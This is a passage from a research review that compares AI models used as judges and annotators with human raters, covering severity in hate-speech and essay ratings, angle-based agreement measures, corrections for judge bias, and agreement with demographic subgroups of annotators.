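The models differ considerably. When a rater at zero is evenly split between "agree" and "strongly agree", GPT-5.4 would choose "strongly agree" 54% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B would choose it 78% of the time.

More capable models tend to have higher severities, which puts them closer to the median person, since all nine estimates are negative. Sachdeva and Boudol checked the trend on 33 models, which they counted as 34 raters because they ran one through two services. They found a correlation of 0.52 between capability and severity, so capability accounts for about a quarter of the variation in severity. This is somewhat weaker evidence than 34 independent observations would be, because 25 of the raters come from four companies and many are successive versions of one model. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest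 possible causes, including changes in post-training over time, the spread of reasoning models and a better grasp of nuance, but their data can't show which are responsible.

### Departures by question, target and order

A model's severity is an average over questions, and the models differ from people in opposite directions on different questions. Of the 90 terms measuring a model's extra severity on a single question, 30 were statistically significant. On the question that asked directly about hate speech, all nine models were less severe than their other answers predicted. They were generally more severe on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

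Two comments illustrate the pattern. One swears at an immigrant and tells them to learn the language. About 65% of people rated it dehumanising, compared with two of the nine models. The other describes violent acts against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models rated it violent, but 75% of people also rated it genocidal, compared with only one model. Sachdeva and Boudol think that the models interpret the extreme questions literally but apply the general label to almost any negative language near the name of a targeted group. They suspect that safety training causes the second tendency, but they did not test this.

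A model's severity also depends on the group a comment targets. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group, severity differed significantly from the model's general severity. This share isn't comparable with the smaller one for questions, because the target analysis used up to 5,990 comments instead of 70 and could detect much smaller differences. All nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than their general severity predicted, and most had a lower one for comments about Jews. The threshold was generally higher for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, it was generally higher among the more capable models and lower among the less capable ones.

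Some of what looks like a model's own threshold depends on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the question order, putting genocide first and sentiment last, most models became more severe. The change was significant for the four with the lowest capability scores. They report an odds ratio of 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B, meaning the reversed order divided its odds of choosing the more hateful option by that amount. If the model had been evenly split between "agree" and "strongly agree", it would now choose "strongly agree" about 35% of the time. The change in odds equals 0.61 points of severity, slightly more than the gap between GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5.4 in the table. The reversed prompt also left out an example from the dehumanisation question, so order may not be the only cause.

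Asking the questions one at a time had less effect on most models, but MiniMax M2.5 moved from −0.40 to −1.03. Because scores can change this much, the order of the models in the table is reliable only for the prompt that produced it.

### A scale built from the models alone

Sachdeva and Boudol built their LLM-only scale from the nine models' ratings of the 5,990 comments. The comment scores on this scale had a rank correlation of 0.916 with those on the human scale. A developer who only needs to sort comments from least to most hateful would lose little by using the models instead of human raters.

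The questions don't line up as well. Respect, insult and attack have similar spacing on both scales, but dehumanisation, violence and genocide are much further apart on the models' scale. A general difference in units can't explain this, because it would have stretched the lower end as well. The models seem to need considerably more evidence than people do before answering yes to the extreme questions. Two questions also change rank on the models' scale, where the general hate speech question is easier to satisfy and dehumanisation is harder.

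The nine models agreed with one another more than people did on every question except genocide. For the general hate speech question, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.861 among the models and 0.662 among people. Yet when the models answered the dehumanisation, violence and genocide questions with all five original options, their thresholds came out in the wrong order, so a higher option did not reliably mean a more hateful comment. The corpus's creators had found a similar fault in the human answers about genocide and had reduced that question to yes or no.

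### Which people have low severity

Sachdeva and Boudol compare the models with the whole distribution of individual people, without dividing it by age, race or politics. Linking severity to these traits would show which groups commonly share a model's threshold. In an invented example, liberal raters have an average severity of −0.4 and conservative raters +0.3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A model at −0.5 would flag hatefulness more readily than 54% of the liberals and 79% of the conservatives. Its threshold would be closer to a typical liberal's, but about a fifth of the conservatives would have a lower one.

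The corpus includes the rater traits this analysis needs, and its creators have used them to study the human raters. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) asked whether people rate comments differently when the comments target their own race. After adjusting for how hateful each comment was, they found that people were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own racial group. They report similar relationships for other kinds of identity. In this corpus, then, a rater's severity varies with whether a comment targets their own group, and a single severity estimate per person would average out much of that variation.

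The results on target groups are harder to interpret because a comment's human score depends on who rated it, and most comments outside the reference set have only a few raters. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), 9% of the annotators are Black and 7% are Latino. The paper probably draws on the same pool of annotators, because its hate speech question has the same wording. If few members of a targeted group rated the comments about that group, the human scores would mostly reflect the thresholds of people outside the group. A model with a low threshold for comments about Muslims might match Muslim raters closely, or it might flag more of these comments than any group of people does.

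An analyst could settle this by estimating the same terms for people. Each model has 14 of them, one for each target group in the analysis. With the same 14 for Black raters, white raters, Muslim raters and so on, the analyst could see which group's profile is closest to each model's. Sachdeva and Boudol did not do this. The comparison would still assume that the ten questions work the same way for all people, which may not be true. In a different set of hate speech ratings, *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that patterns of response to the questions varied with the raters' age and personality.

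### Summaries rated on two separate scales

The news summary study in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* also uses a many-facet Rasch model, but without anchoring. The data are 1,600 summaries from the SummEval benchmark. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each one for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The researchers had 17 open models rate the same summaries and fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the AI ratings.

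Fitting the human and AI panels separately lets an analyst compare how they rank the summaries. The rank correlation between the two sets of quality scores was 0.37. It rose only to 0.41 when the researchers kept just the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, but to 0.69 when they also limited the human panel to experts. These models might judge more like experts than like crowdworkers, but noisier crowd ratings would produce the same pattern, because noise lowers any correlation.

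Separate fits can't show whether the AI models are stricter than people. In each fit, the researchers set the average rater severity to zero, so the average person and the average model get the same value however differently they mark. As a check, the researchers also fit one statistical model to the pooled ratings, but they used it to compare which summaries were hard to judge and reported no severities from it.

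Their measure of hardness, residual hardness, is the average gap between the ratings a summary received and the ratings the fitted model expected. If the model expects 3.8 from two raters who give 2 and 5, the gaps are 1.8 and 1.2, and the hardness is 1.5. Over the 6,400 combinations of summary and quality, human and AI hardness had a rank correlation of just 0.09, or 0.10 with the pooled fit. A case counts as hard if its hardness is above the panel's own median. Judging consistency was hard for the models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while judging coherence was hard for the models in 35% and for people in 57%. So even where AI raters and people rank summaries similarly, they can rate different ones erratically. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, and stronger models might well be better at checking a summary against its source.

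### Essay grades and changes between versions

In hate speech ratings, low severity means finding more fault, but a severe essay grader gives low marks, because a higher rating is praise. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays written as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average marks ranged from 30 points above the human reference, for Llama 3.3 70B, to 189 below it, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' correlations with the human marks were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a grader by correlation would not have noticed the 219-point difference in average marks.

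Trained people differ far less than the models do. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each graded by two trained raters whose average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale. The range of the models' averages on the same essays was between 15% and 33% of the scale. A range over eleven models will exceed the gap between two people, but the models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times that implied by the human pair.

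A model's severity also changed when its provider released a new version:

| Older version | Newer version | Change in average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. Sonnet became more generous and then much harsher, so its changes show no steady trend to extrapolate. A finding that "Claude Sonnet" grades like a certain group of teachers could be out of date with the next release. Sunkavalli reached all the models through one hosting platform, and some of the change may come from the platform rather than the models. The provider cut off his access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so that model has no English results.

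He had predicted that such changes would shift severity without affecting agreement with people, but agreement also moved in four of the five cases. He reports this failure and a second one, that correcting for severity did not reliably change the ranking of the models. He is the sole author of the preprint, and he controlled the record showing that he fixed his hypotheses before collecting data. He uploaded the public copy afterwards. The study can't link severity to any group of people, because the essays come with no information about the writers' backgrounds, and the Portuguese ones with none about the individual graders.

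### What one number per rater can show

Severity is useful when the absolute score matters, as with a pass mark or a threshold for removing a comment, but it is a poor guide to whose views a model shares, partly because it doesn't carry over from one task to another. Claude Opus 4.6 is less severe than the median person about hate speech, yet it marked the Portuguese essays 147 points below the human reference, although in the everyday sense it was harsher than people on both tasks. Llama 3.3 70B gave higher ratings than people on both tasks but marked the English essays well below the human graders, so it doesn't seem to have a general habit of choosing higher options.

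A model's severity on the same essays can depend on the grading format and the wording of the instructions. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall mark instead of five separate ones, severity shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks, and some models became harsher while others became more lenient. Rewording the instructions in Portuguese mostly preserved the models' order of severity, but rewording them in English changed it substantially.

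Correcting for severity also leaves most of the models' disagreement with people. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to estimate each model's average offset, then subtracted it from the model's other marks. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160. Part of the remaining error must be noise in the human marks, but the models also differed from one another. Differences in their average severity made up 16.7% of the variance in the marks, and their disagreements about individual essays made up another 14.3%. A scale with one number per rater treats the second part as error, even though that part would contain any resemblance between a model and a particular group of people over which essays deserve higher marks.

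## Whether AI judges vary along the same lines as people

Besides its severity, a judge has a pattern, meaning which answers it scores above its own average and which below. Two raters can be equally severe and have opposite patterns. We can compare two patterns by treating each as an arrow and measuring the angle between them.

### Angles between sets of scores

Suppose a person scores four answers 2, 2, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average leaves (1, 1, −1, −1), an arrow in a space with one axis per answer. Judge A scores the answers 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which becomes (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). This arrow is half as long as the person's but points the same way, so the angle between them is zero. Judge A ranks the answers as the person does but uses a narrower part of the scale. Judge B uses the whole scale, scoring the answers 2, 0, 2 and 0, which becomes (1, −1, 1, −1). This arrow is as long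 as the person's but at a right angle to it, which means the two sets of scores are uncorrelated.

The cosine of this angle is the Pearson correlation, r, between the two sets of scores. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, drop the sign of the correlation, so their angles run from 0° to 90°:

angle = arccos |r|

A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, and 0.25 to about 75.5°. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in one rater's scores that the other rater's scores can account for, which is about 6% at 75.5°. Even unrelated scores rarely form an angle of exactly 90°, so wide angles need a baseline for comparison. When Mukherjee and colleagues shuffled the human scores for 1,182 answers, the angles averaged 88.6° to 88.7°.

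They also report a spread ratio, the standard deviation of a judge's scores divided by that of the human scores. It is 0.5 for judge A and 1 for judge B.

Their third measure, effective rank, applies when a judge scores each answer on several criteria. It is the smallest number of independent directions that account for 95% of the variation in those scores. A judge that gives each answer the same mark for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness has an effective rank of 1. On a set of medical answers scored on these four criteria, the human scores had an effective rank of 4, while 11 of 14 language models had a rank of 3 or less. But effective rank hardly predicted which judges were closer to people (the correlation was 0.12 across 40 judges), because a judge's scores can vary in four ways that people don't care about.

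With several criteria, the researchers can also compare the whole set of directions a judge uses with the set people use. Because they take the largest principal angle between the two sets, the result is much wider than the angle for a single criterion. For the same five judges, the angles are 61° to 75° with a single criterion and 84° to 89° with the whole set, so an angle means little unless we know how the researchers computed it.

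### A fair comparison with people

An angle of 75° is wide, but so are the angles between people. To find out how wide, Mukherjee and colleagues used answers with three human ratings each. They held out one rater, averaged the other two, and measured the angle between the held-out rater and that average, which is the human floor. They then measured each AI judge against the same two-rater average.

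The judge and the held-out person need the same target because an average is easier to match than an individual. Averaging cancels some of the raters' quirks. If a judge has a correlation of r with each rater, and the raters have a correlation of h with one another and similar spreads, then

correlation with the mean of k raters = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)h))

On one criterion, task quality, r was 0.418 and h was 0.474. By the formula, the judge's correlation with the mean of two raters is 0.49, and the held-out third rater's is 0.55, so the person agrees with the other two more closely than the judge does. The judge's correlation with the mean of all three raters is 0.52. Comparing that figure with the 0.474 between two individuals would wrongly suggest that the AI judges match people better than people match one another.

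### Five AI judges and three human ratings

The full study covers 42 judges: 15 language models and 27 variants that the researchers trained, calibrated or prompted with examples. Of its two benchmarks in Indian languages, only one has three separate human ratings per answer, and only five of the models judged it: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Its 1,182 answers, in eight languages, are about health, finance and everyday life. The raters scored linguistic acceptability, hallucinations (invented facts) and task quality, which covers constraints that a rater can verify.

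| Criterion | Correlation between two judges | Between two people | Between a judge and a person | Judge's angle | Human floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 75.4° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 73.1° | 63.8° |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 60.7° | 56.4° |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agree with one another as closely as people do, but they agree much less closely with people. They seem to share a view of acceptable language that differs from the one people share. The held-out person accounts for about 19% of the variation in the other two raters' average, and a typical judge accounts for about 6%. On task quality the gap is much smaller, and the best single judge, at 55.3°, is closer to the two-rater average than the held-out person is.

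Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that judges can nearly match people on checkable criteria but not on subjective ones. Only one of their criteria is classed as checkable. They count hallucinations as subjective, although a rater can in principle check whether an answer invents facts. Results also vary by language. The correlation between two judges exceeds that between a judge and a person by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu.

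Three ratings per answer also limit what the study can show about people. The researchers use a participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², to estimate how many dimensions human disagreement has. Each λ is the variation along one independent direction of the raters' scores. For three raters with equal spreads, the ratio is 1 if they all give the same scores and 3 if their scores are unrelated. It was about 2.1 for task quality and 2.4 for the other criteria. The researchers suggest using the ratio to spot difficult criteria before running any AI judge.

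For three raters with equal spreads, the ratio equals 3 / (1 + 2h²). The correlations in the table give 2.07 for task quality and 2.39 for linguistic acceptability, so the measure is mostly another way of expressing how much people agree. With three raters, it can't exceed 3, however many ways people differ. The human floor also doesn't show whose views are in the average.

### What panels and training change

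Averaging several judges brings them closer to people. The angle falls from 75.4° for one judge to 67.6° for all five on linguistic acceptability, and from 73.1° to 65.5° on hallucinations. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate to 66.5° and 64.6° for a panel of unlimited size, and conclude that no panel of such judges would reach the human floor on either criterion.

That conclusion looks too strong. It depends on each extra judge adding about 0.6 times the improvement of the one before. The formula for averaging raters also works for judges, with h now the correlation between judges, and it reproduces the hallucination angles for two to five judges to within 0.4°. By that formula, the improvements shrink more slowly, so eight judges like these would reach the floor of 63.8° and a very large panel would reach about 60.5°. The comparison does favour the panel, because an average of many judges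 is compared with a single person.

Panels also provide less independent evidence than their size suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones because their errors were correlated.

Training on human labels, by contrast, mainly widened the spread of the models' scores. On the medical benchmark, Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, then applied preference training. The average spread ratio rose from 0.32 to 1.08, but the angle to the human scores fell only from 87.7° to 87.1°. The models had learned to use the whole scale, as judge A would if it doubled the gaps between its scores, but their preferences stayed mostly the same or changed in ways unrelated to human views. At most 3.5% of the squared size of each change was in the direction of the human scores.

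This benchmark is a weaker test than the one with three ratings. It merges 15 annotators' scores into a single set without identifying the annotators, so there is no human floor. If the annotators disagreed enough, even a judge that closely matched one of them would be at a wide angle to the merged scores. The study could also easily miss a small rotation, because the 95% interval for each judge's angle is 6.3° wide.

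### Giving an axis a meaning

An angle shows how far a judge's pattern is from people's, but not what they disagree about. Mukherjee and colleagues looked at individual medical answers and saw judges rewarding completeness where people gave more weight to affordability and emotional reassurance. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) search for such differences systematically in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*.

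The researchers took 27,734 pairs of answers from PRISM, Community Alignment and LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors compare chatbots. They left out questions with an objectively correct answer and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose the better answer in each remaining pair. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, then subtracted one list from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using about four features from a fixed set of 32. Each feature is an axis along which two answers can differ.

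To name an axis, they showed GPT-5.1 the five pairs that differed most along it and asked what distinguished the answers. They then gave GPT-5 mini the description and 100 other pairs, and checked whether it could tell which answer in each pair was at which end of the axis. Eighteen of the 32 axes passed. Only 4 of 32 passed when they used principal component analysis, which is closer to the factor models described earlier.

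These axes come from the texts, not the ratings, so people may not disagree along them at all. The researchers therefore made separate estimates for each AI judge and for the human raters as a whole of how much being at one end of an axis changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length and the other axes constant. One axis runs from flexibility and acceptance of uncertainty to concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes. All three judges favoured the concrete end, while people favoured the flexible one. On an axis about fulfilling harmful or inappropriate requests, the effect was about six percentage points lower for Claude and GPT-5.1 than for people, so both leaned more toward refusal.

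The judges also differed from one another. Claude was the only rater, human or AI, to penalise answers that took a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of AI. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three judges preferred longer answers but another, Skywork, did not.

On some axes, people's preferences vary widely and an AI judge's are at one end. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), human raters chose a reasoning model's story over another model's 55.2% of the time, with large differences between annotators. An AI judge that combined several configurations chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs. A judge like this can't distinguish people who like such stories from people who don't, although its own preference is closer to the first group's.

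Wedgwood and colleagues' Reddit results show why the sign of a correlation matters. On academic and legal advice, GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users about 30% of the time, whereas judges and people agreed about 70% of the time on the main dataset. If both answers win equally often, those rates correspond to correlations of −0.4 and 0.4, which both give an angle of 66° when the sign is ignored. In the legal cases, GPT-5.1 was more cautious than the users about calling the police, filing lawsuits and installing surveillance equipment.

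The 18 named axes leave much of the judges' behaviour unexplained. Even the full set of 32 axes predicted the judges' choices with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Methods trained to predict those choices scored 0.81 to 0.84 but produced at most six axes with a valid description. The descriptions depend on two GPT models, one of which was also a judge in the study, and would be more convincing if people checked them independently.

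### Correcting a judge toward a human score

If we can name the ways in which a judge departs from people, we can try to subtract them. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, do this with a model they call Bridge. It gives each answer, or pair of answers, a latent human score Z_H and supposes that the judge's score is

Z_J = β Z_H + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

where each x is a feature such as length, sentiment or formatting, and each γ is the extra weight the judge gives it. In terms of arrows, β changes the length and the γ terms can change the direction.

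To fit the model, the researchers obtain the probability that the judge gives each possible rating, either from the language model's output probabilities or by running the judge repeatedly. They convert those probabilities to a score, then use human labels to estimate β, γ and the cutoffs between human ratings. Suppose β is 1 and the only feature is length, with a γ of 0.5 for every 100 words above average. If the judge's score is 2 for an answer 200 words longer than average, the estimated human score is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. A statistical test of whether γ is zero checks whether the judge weighs length differently from people.

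Bridge corrects a judge's preferences only where they differ from people's. If the judge favors long answers as much as people do, γ is zero and Bridge leaves that preference alone. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that removing it would move the judge further from people. A developer might still want to remove it for other reasons.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on Chatbot Arena and BigGen Bench, a benchmark for rating language model outputs. Judgements corrected with Bridge matched human ratings more closely and gave more accurate probabilities. They also report better predictions from a version without any features, which can adjust how the judge uses the scale but not which answers it ranks higher. Some of the gap between judges and people therefore comes from using the scale differently. Bridge can only correct for features that the analyst includes, and the axes of Wedgwood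 and colleagues might be a useful source of them.

### Whether human scores lie in the judges' space

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, start from the judges and ask whether some combination of their patterns can reproduce human preferences. Their items are chatbots, each with a score that summarises many comparisons. A separate term for each judge captures its tendency to choose whichever answer comes first. With that removed, judge k's list of scores for all the chatbots is

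s_k = g_k μ + u_k1 v₁ + u_k2 v₂ + …

The list μ is the direction the judges share, and g_k is how strongly judge k follows it. The lists v₁ and v₂ are directions along which the judges disagree, and the u terms are judge k's positions on them. Cai and colleagues then suppose that the human scores have the same form:

s_H = c₀ μ + c₁ v₁ + c₂ v₂ + …

If this is true, we need to estimate only the few c values from human comparisons, instead of a separate score for every chatbot. Take 21 chatbots, three directions and 200 human comparisons. Without the restriction there are 20 free scores, since the scale has no natural zero. To a first approximation, the excess risk, which is how much worse the estimates predict a new human choice than the true scores would, is the number of free values divided by twice the number of comparisons:

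without the restriction: 20 / (2 × 200) = 0.05

with the restriction: 3 / (2 × 200) = 0.0075

The restriction cuts the estimation error by 85% if it holds. If people care about something that no combination of the judges' directions can express, the restriction adds an error that more human data can't remove. In this example, the restriction is still worthwhile if that added error is below 0.0425. With 2,000 comparisons the limit falls to 0.00425, because the estimate from human data alone is already more accurate. Cai and colleagues therefore also offer an adaptive version that relies less on the judges when the human comparisons contradict them.

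The researchers tested DIAL with 21 AI judges and more than 410,000 AI judgements on three benchmarks, the largest of which was Chatbot Arena, with 20 chatbots. With fewer than 800 human labels on Chatbot Arena, a model fitted to the human comparisons alone sometimes had no finite solution, but DIAL still produced rankings close to those from held-out human labels. A simpler method that adjusts the judges' shared scores to fit a human ranking did almost as well, and was slightly better with 3,200 labels. With only 2,000 AI judgements, the adaptive version kept improving as the researchers added human labels, while the version tied to the judges' shared direction hardly improved.

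Adding directions of disagreement barely helped, so the judges' shared direction was enough to describe the pooled human ranking. Mukherjee and colleagues did find a wide gap between the judges' shared pattern and people's, but they compared scores for individual answers, while DIAL ranks whole chatbots. Idiosyncratic judgements about single answers partly cancel when a chatbot's score combines hundreds of them. The chatbots also ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Dolly, which makes it easier to agree on a ranking. Cai and colleagues also excluded ties, which made up 30% of the human labels on Chatbot Arena. A judge could therefore rank these chatbots as people do and still choose differently from them on many of the contested pairs that matter for training.

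The judges' shared direction also failed to fit the human scores for part of the data. Cai and colleagues divided the Chatbot Arena conversations into 6,910 with English prompts and 828 with prompts in other languages, and tested the fit in each part. For the other languages, with all the available calibration labels, the test rejected the direction estimated from the whole dataset in every usable split of the data, but never rejected a direction re-estimated from the judges' verdicts on those conversations alone. The judges did agree with people about these chatbots' answers in other languages, but the direction estimated from the whole dataset did not capture this agreement because most of the prompts were in English.

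### Separate targets for subgroups

Bridge and DIAL both pool people into a single target, as the Bradley-Terry reward models described earlier do. Correcting a judge therefore moves it closer to a compromise between people who disagree, which may raise or lower its agreement with either side. The split by prompt language doesn't solve this, because it divides conversations instead of people. Cai and colleagues list differences between people's preferences as a subject for future work.

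DIAL's equations suggest a way to compare people with AI judges, although this is an inference from the method, not a published result. An analyst could estimate separate c values for each subgroup, such as younger and older raters, on the same directions already used to place the judges. With three directions, each group would need only three values, so a few hundred comparisons per group might be enough. Suppose the younger raters are at (1, 0.4, 0), the older raters at (1, −0.4, 0) and a judge at (1, 0.3, 0). The judge agrees with both groups on the first direction, which the judges share, and is closer to the younger raters on the second, where the two groups disagree. People who choose less consistently have smaller values on every direction, so comparing angles would probably be safer than comparing distances.

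This would reverse the anchoring recommended earlier, because the AI judges would define the map and people would be placed on it. If groups of people disagreed about something on which all the judges agree, the disagreement might appear only as poor fit, so an analyst should ideally repeat the exercise on a map built from human ratings.

Searches of recent preprints found no study that fits one multidimensional preference space to both AI judges and human raters with recorded traits. The closest is *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which compares 23 open models with demographic groups on ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. It compares each judge with each group's distribution of labels, so it can show which group a judge matches best, but not the directions along which the groups and judges differ.

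## AI labels compared with subgroups of human annotators

Several research teams have compared AI labels with those of human subgroups without estimating a map. They take a dataset that records its annotators' traits, have a language model label the same texts, and measure how well the model agrees with women, men, Black annotators, white annotators and so on. This requires no new human labels, but the teams have reached conflicting conclusions, sometimes from the same data. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them. One team used POPQUORN, a collection of comments and emails rated for offensiveness and politeness, and found that models agreed best with white people and with women. Another team used the same collection and found closer agreement with white people but not with women.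 A third used other data and found the closest agreement with Asian Americans.

### Two measures of agreement

One way to measure agreement between a model and a group of annotators is to average the group's labels for each text and correlate those averages with the model's labels. The other is to compare the model with individual annotators. Each human label counts as a match if the model chose the same one, and a logistic regression estimates how the odds of a match vary with the annotator's traits. The two measures can disagree about which group the model resembles more, because how harshly a group rates overall affects exact matches but not correlations.

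Correlations also tend to be higher for larger groups, because an average of many people's ratings is easier to match than one person's. Suppose a model has a correlation of 0.4 with every annotator, and any two annotators also have a correlation of 0.4. If six white people and one Black person rate each comment, the averaging formula from the previous section gives the model a correlation of 0.57 with the white average and 0.40 with the Black annotator. The model resembles all seven people equally, but a researcher would see a racial gap of 0.17. Comparing each group with random sets of annotators of the same size avoids this error.

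### When one group rates easier texts

In most crowdsourced datasets, each person labels only a small share of the texts, so two groups can get different mixtures of easy and hard texts. Suppose a model matches 90% of human labels on clear comments and 50% on borderline comments, whoever the annotator is. Suppose also that group P happened to label mostly clear comments and group Q mostly borderline ones.

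| Group | Matches on clear comments | Matches on borderline comments | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82% |
| Q | 36 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 66% |

The 16-point gap comes entirely from the mix of clear and borderline comments. Even if the model matched Q on 95% of clear comments and 55% of borderline ones, its overall agreement with Q would be 71%, and it would still look closer to P. Text difficulty is a confounder here because it is related to both the group and the agreement rate. To remove its effect, a researcher can have everyone rate the same texts or include each text's difficulty in the regression.

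### Safety ratings of the same 350 conversations

DICES, a dataset about chatbot safety, takes the first approach. In one part of the dataset, every annotator rated the same 350 conversations between people and LaMDA, a Google chatbot, about sensitive topics. According to *GRASP* (2023), the creators of DICES sought roughly equal numbers of American raters in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used the ratings of 112 of these people to study whose safety judgments language models match. They counted an annotator as rating a conversation unsafe if the annotator saw harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation or polarisation in the chatbot's response.

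GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the average ratings of all 112 annotators. The median annotator correlated at 0.51 with that average, so GPT-4 agreed with the consensus more than most individuals did. The average of three random annotators correlated more strongly, at 0.72. When Movva and colleagues split the annotators into random halves, the two halves' averages correlated at 0.95, so noise in the human ratings can explain very little of GPT-4's disagreement with the consensus.

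Movva and colleagues divided the annotators into ten groups by race and gender, with an average of about 11 people in each. They then shuffled the trait labels 5,000 times to see how much GPT-4's correlation with a group of a given size varies by chance. All ten correlations fell within the range that covered 99% of the shuffles, but the ranges were wide. For a group the size of the Latina women's, the range was 0.44 to 0.64, so a real difference of nearly 0.1 in either direction could have gone undetected. They conclude that the dataset is "too small to resolve whether there are significant demographic differences in alignment". DICES was still large enough for an earlier analysis, which they cite, to find differences in the groups' own ratings. White men, for example, were more likely to call a conversation safe.

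Annotators within a group also differed widely in how well they agreed with GPT-4. The standard deviation of individual annotators' correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 overall and ranged from 0.075 to 0.132 within single groups. If race and gender largely determined who agrees with GPT-4, the spread within groups would be consistently smaller than the overall spread.

The content of the conversations may better explain which people GPT-4 resembles. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most people rated unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given innocuous advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. Of the 21 conversations where GPT-4 was stricter than most people, 15 involved a stereotype or a neutral reply to a hateful remark. So the people closest to GPT-4 may be those who tolerate advice from chatbots but object to stereotypes, which demographic questions don't record.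 OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, and its newer models may rate such conversations differently.

### Five datasets of offensive language

To find out which group differences recur, Alipour and colleagues combined five datasets of offensive language and hate speech, with 219,359 human labels in total. They had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open model Solar answer the same questions as the annotators. The table shows GPT-4o mini's correlation with each group's average label.

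| Dataset | White | Black | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| NLPositionality | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

All three models correlated more strongly with white annotators than with Black annotators in all five datasets. The other differences were less consistent. The models were closer to women in four datasets and to men in the fifth. Two of the models were closer to Hispanic annotators than to white ones in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, but the order reversed in the two other datasets with Hispanic annotators.

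The correlations probably exaggerate the gap between white and Black annotators. White people accounted for between 62% and 83% of the annotations or annotators in each dataset, so the white average for a text will usually include more people. The regression on individual labels doesn't have this problem. Alipour and colleagues included gender, ethnicity, the difficulty of each text (how widely its labels were spread) and the annotator's sensitivity (how offensive they found a text compared with others who rated it). They also included how closely the annotator agreed with people of the same ethnicity and gender, and the label itself, because models might prefer some labels.

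The next table converts their estimates to a common unit, the chance that the model matches a label. It shows what a 50% chance becomes when one factor changes at a time.

| Change | Chance of a match (from 50%) |
|---|---|
| Annotator is Black instead of white | 47% |
| Annotator is Asian instead of white | 47% |
| Annotator is a woman instead of a man | 49% |
| Annotator is more sensitive by two standard deviations | 62% |
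| Text is more difficult by two standard deviations | 15% |

Race changes the chance of a match by about three percentage points, far less than one would expect from the correlations of 0.67 and 0.42 in POPQUORN. The estimated effect for women is slightly negative, although the models correlate more strongly with women than with men in four of the five datasets. The direction of the gender effect therefore depends on the measure, which may be one reason earlier teams disagreed about it.

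A regression that predicted misalignment from only demographic traits and the dataset had a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means the predictors don't help and 1 means they predict perfectly. Adding the other variables raised it to 0.213. Demographics therefore explain little of the misalignment, and most of it remains unexplained even with all the variables.

The extra variables did not account for the gap between white and Black annotators, which widened slightly when Alipour and colleagues added them. Without them, the chance of a match with a Black annotator was 48% on the table's scale. Adjusting for sensitivity is debatable, though. Sensitivity is close to severity in the Rasch model, with the sign reversed, and a group may be more sensitive because its members recognise insults that others miss. In that case, the adjustment removes part of a real difference between the groups.

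### Four datasets and three prompts

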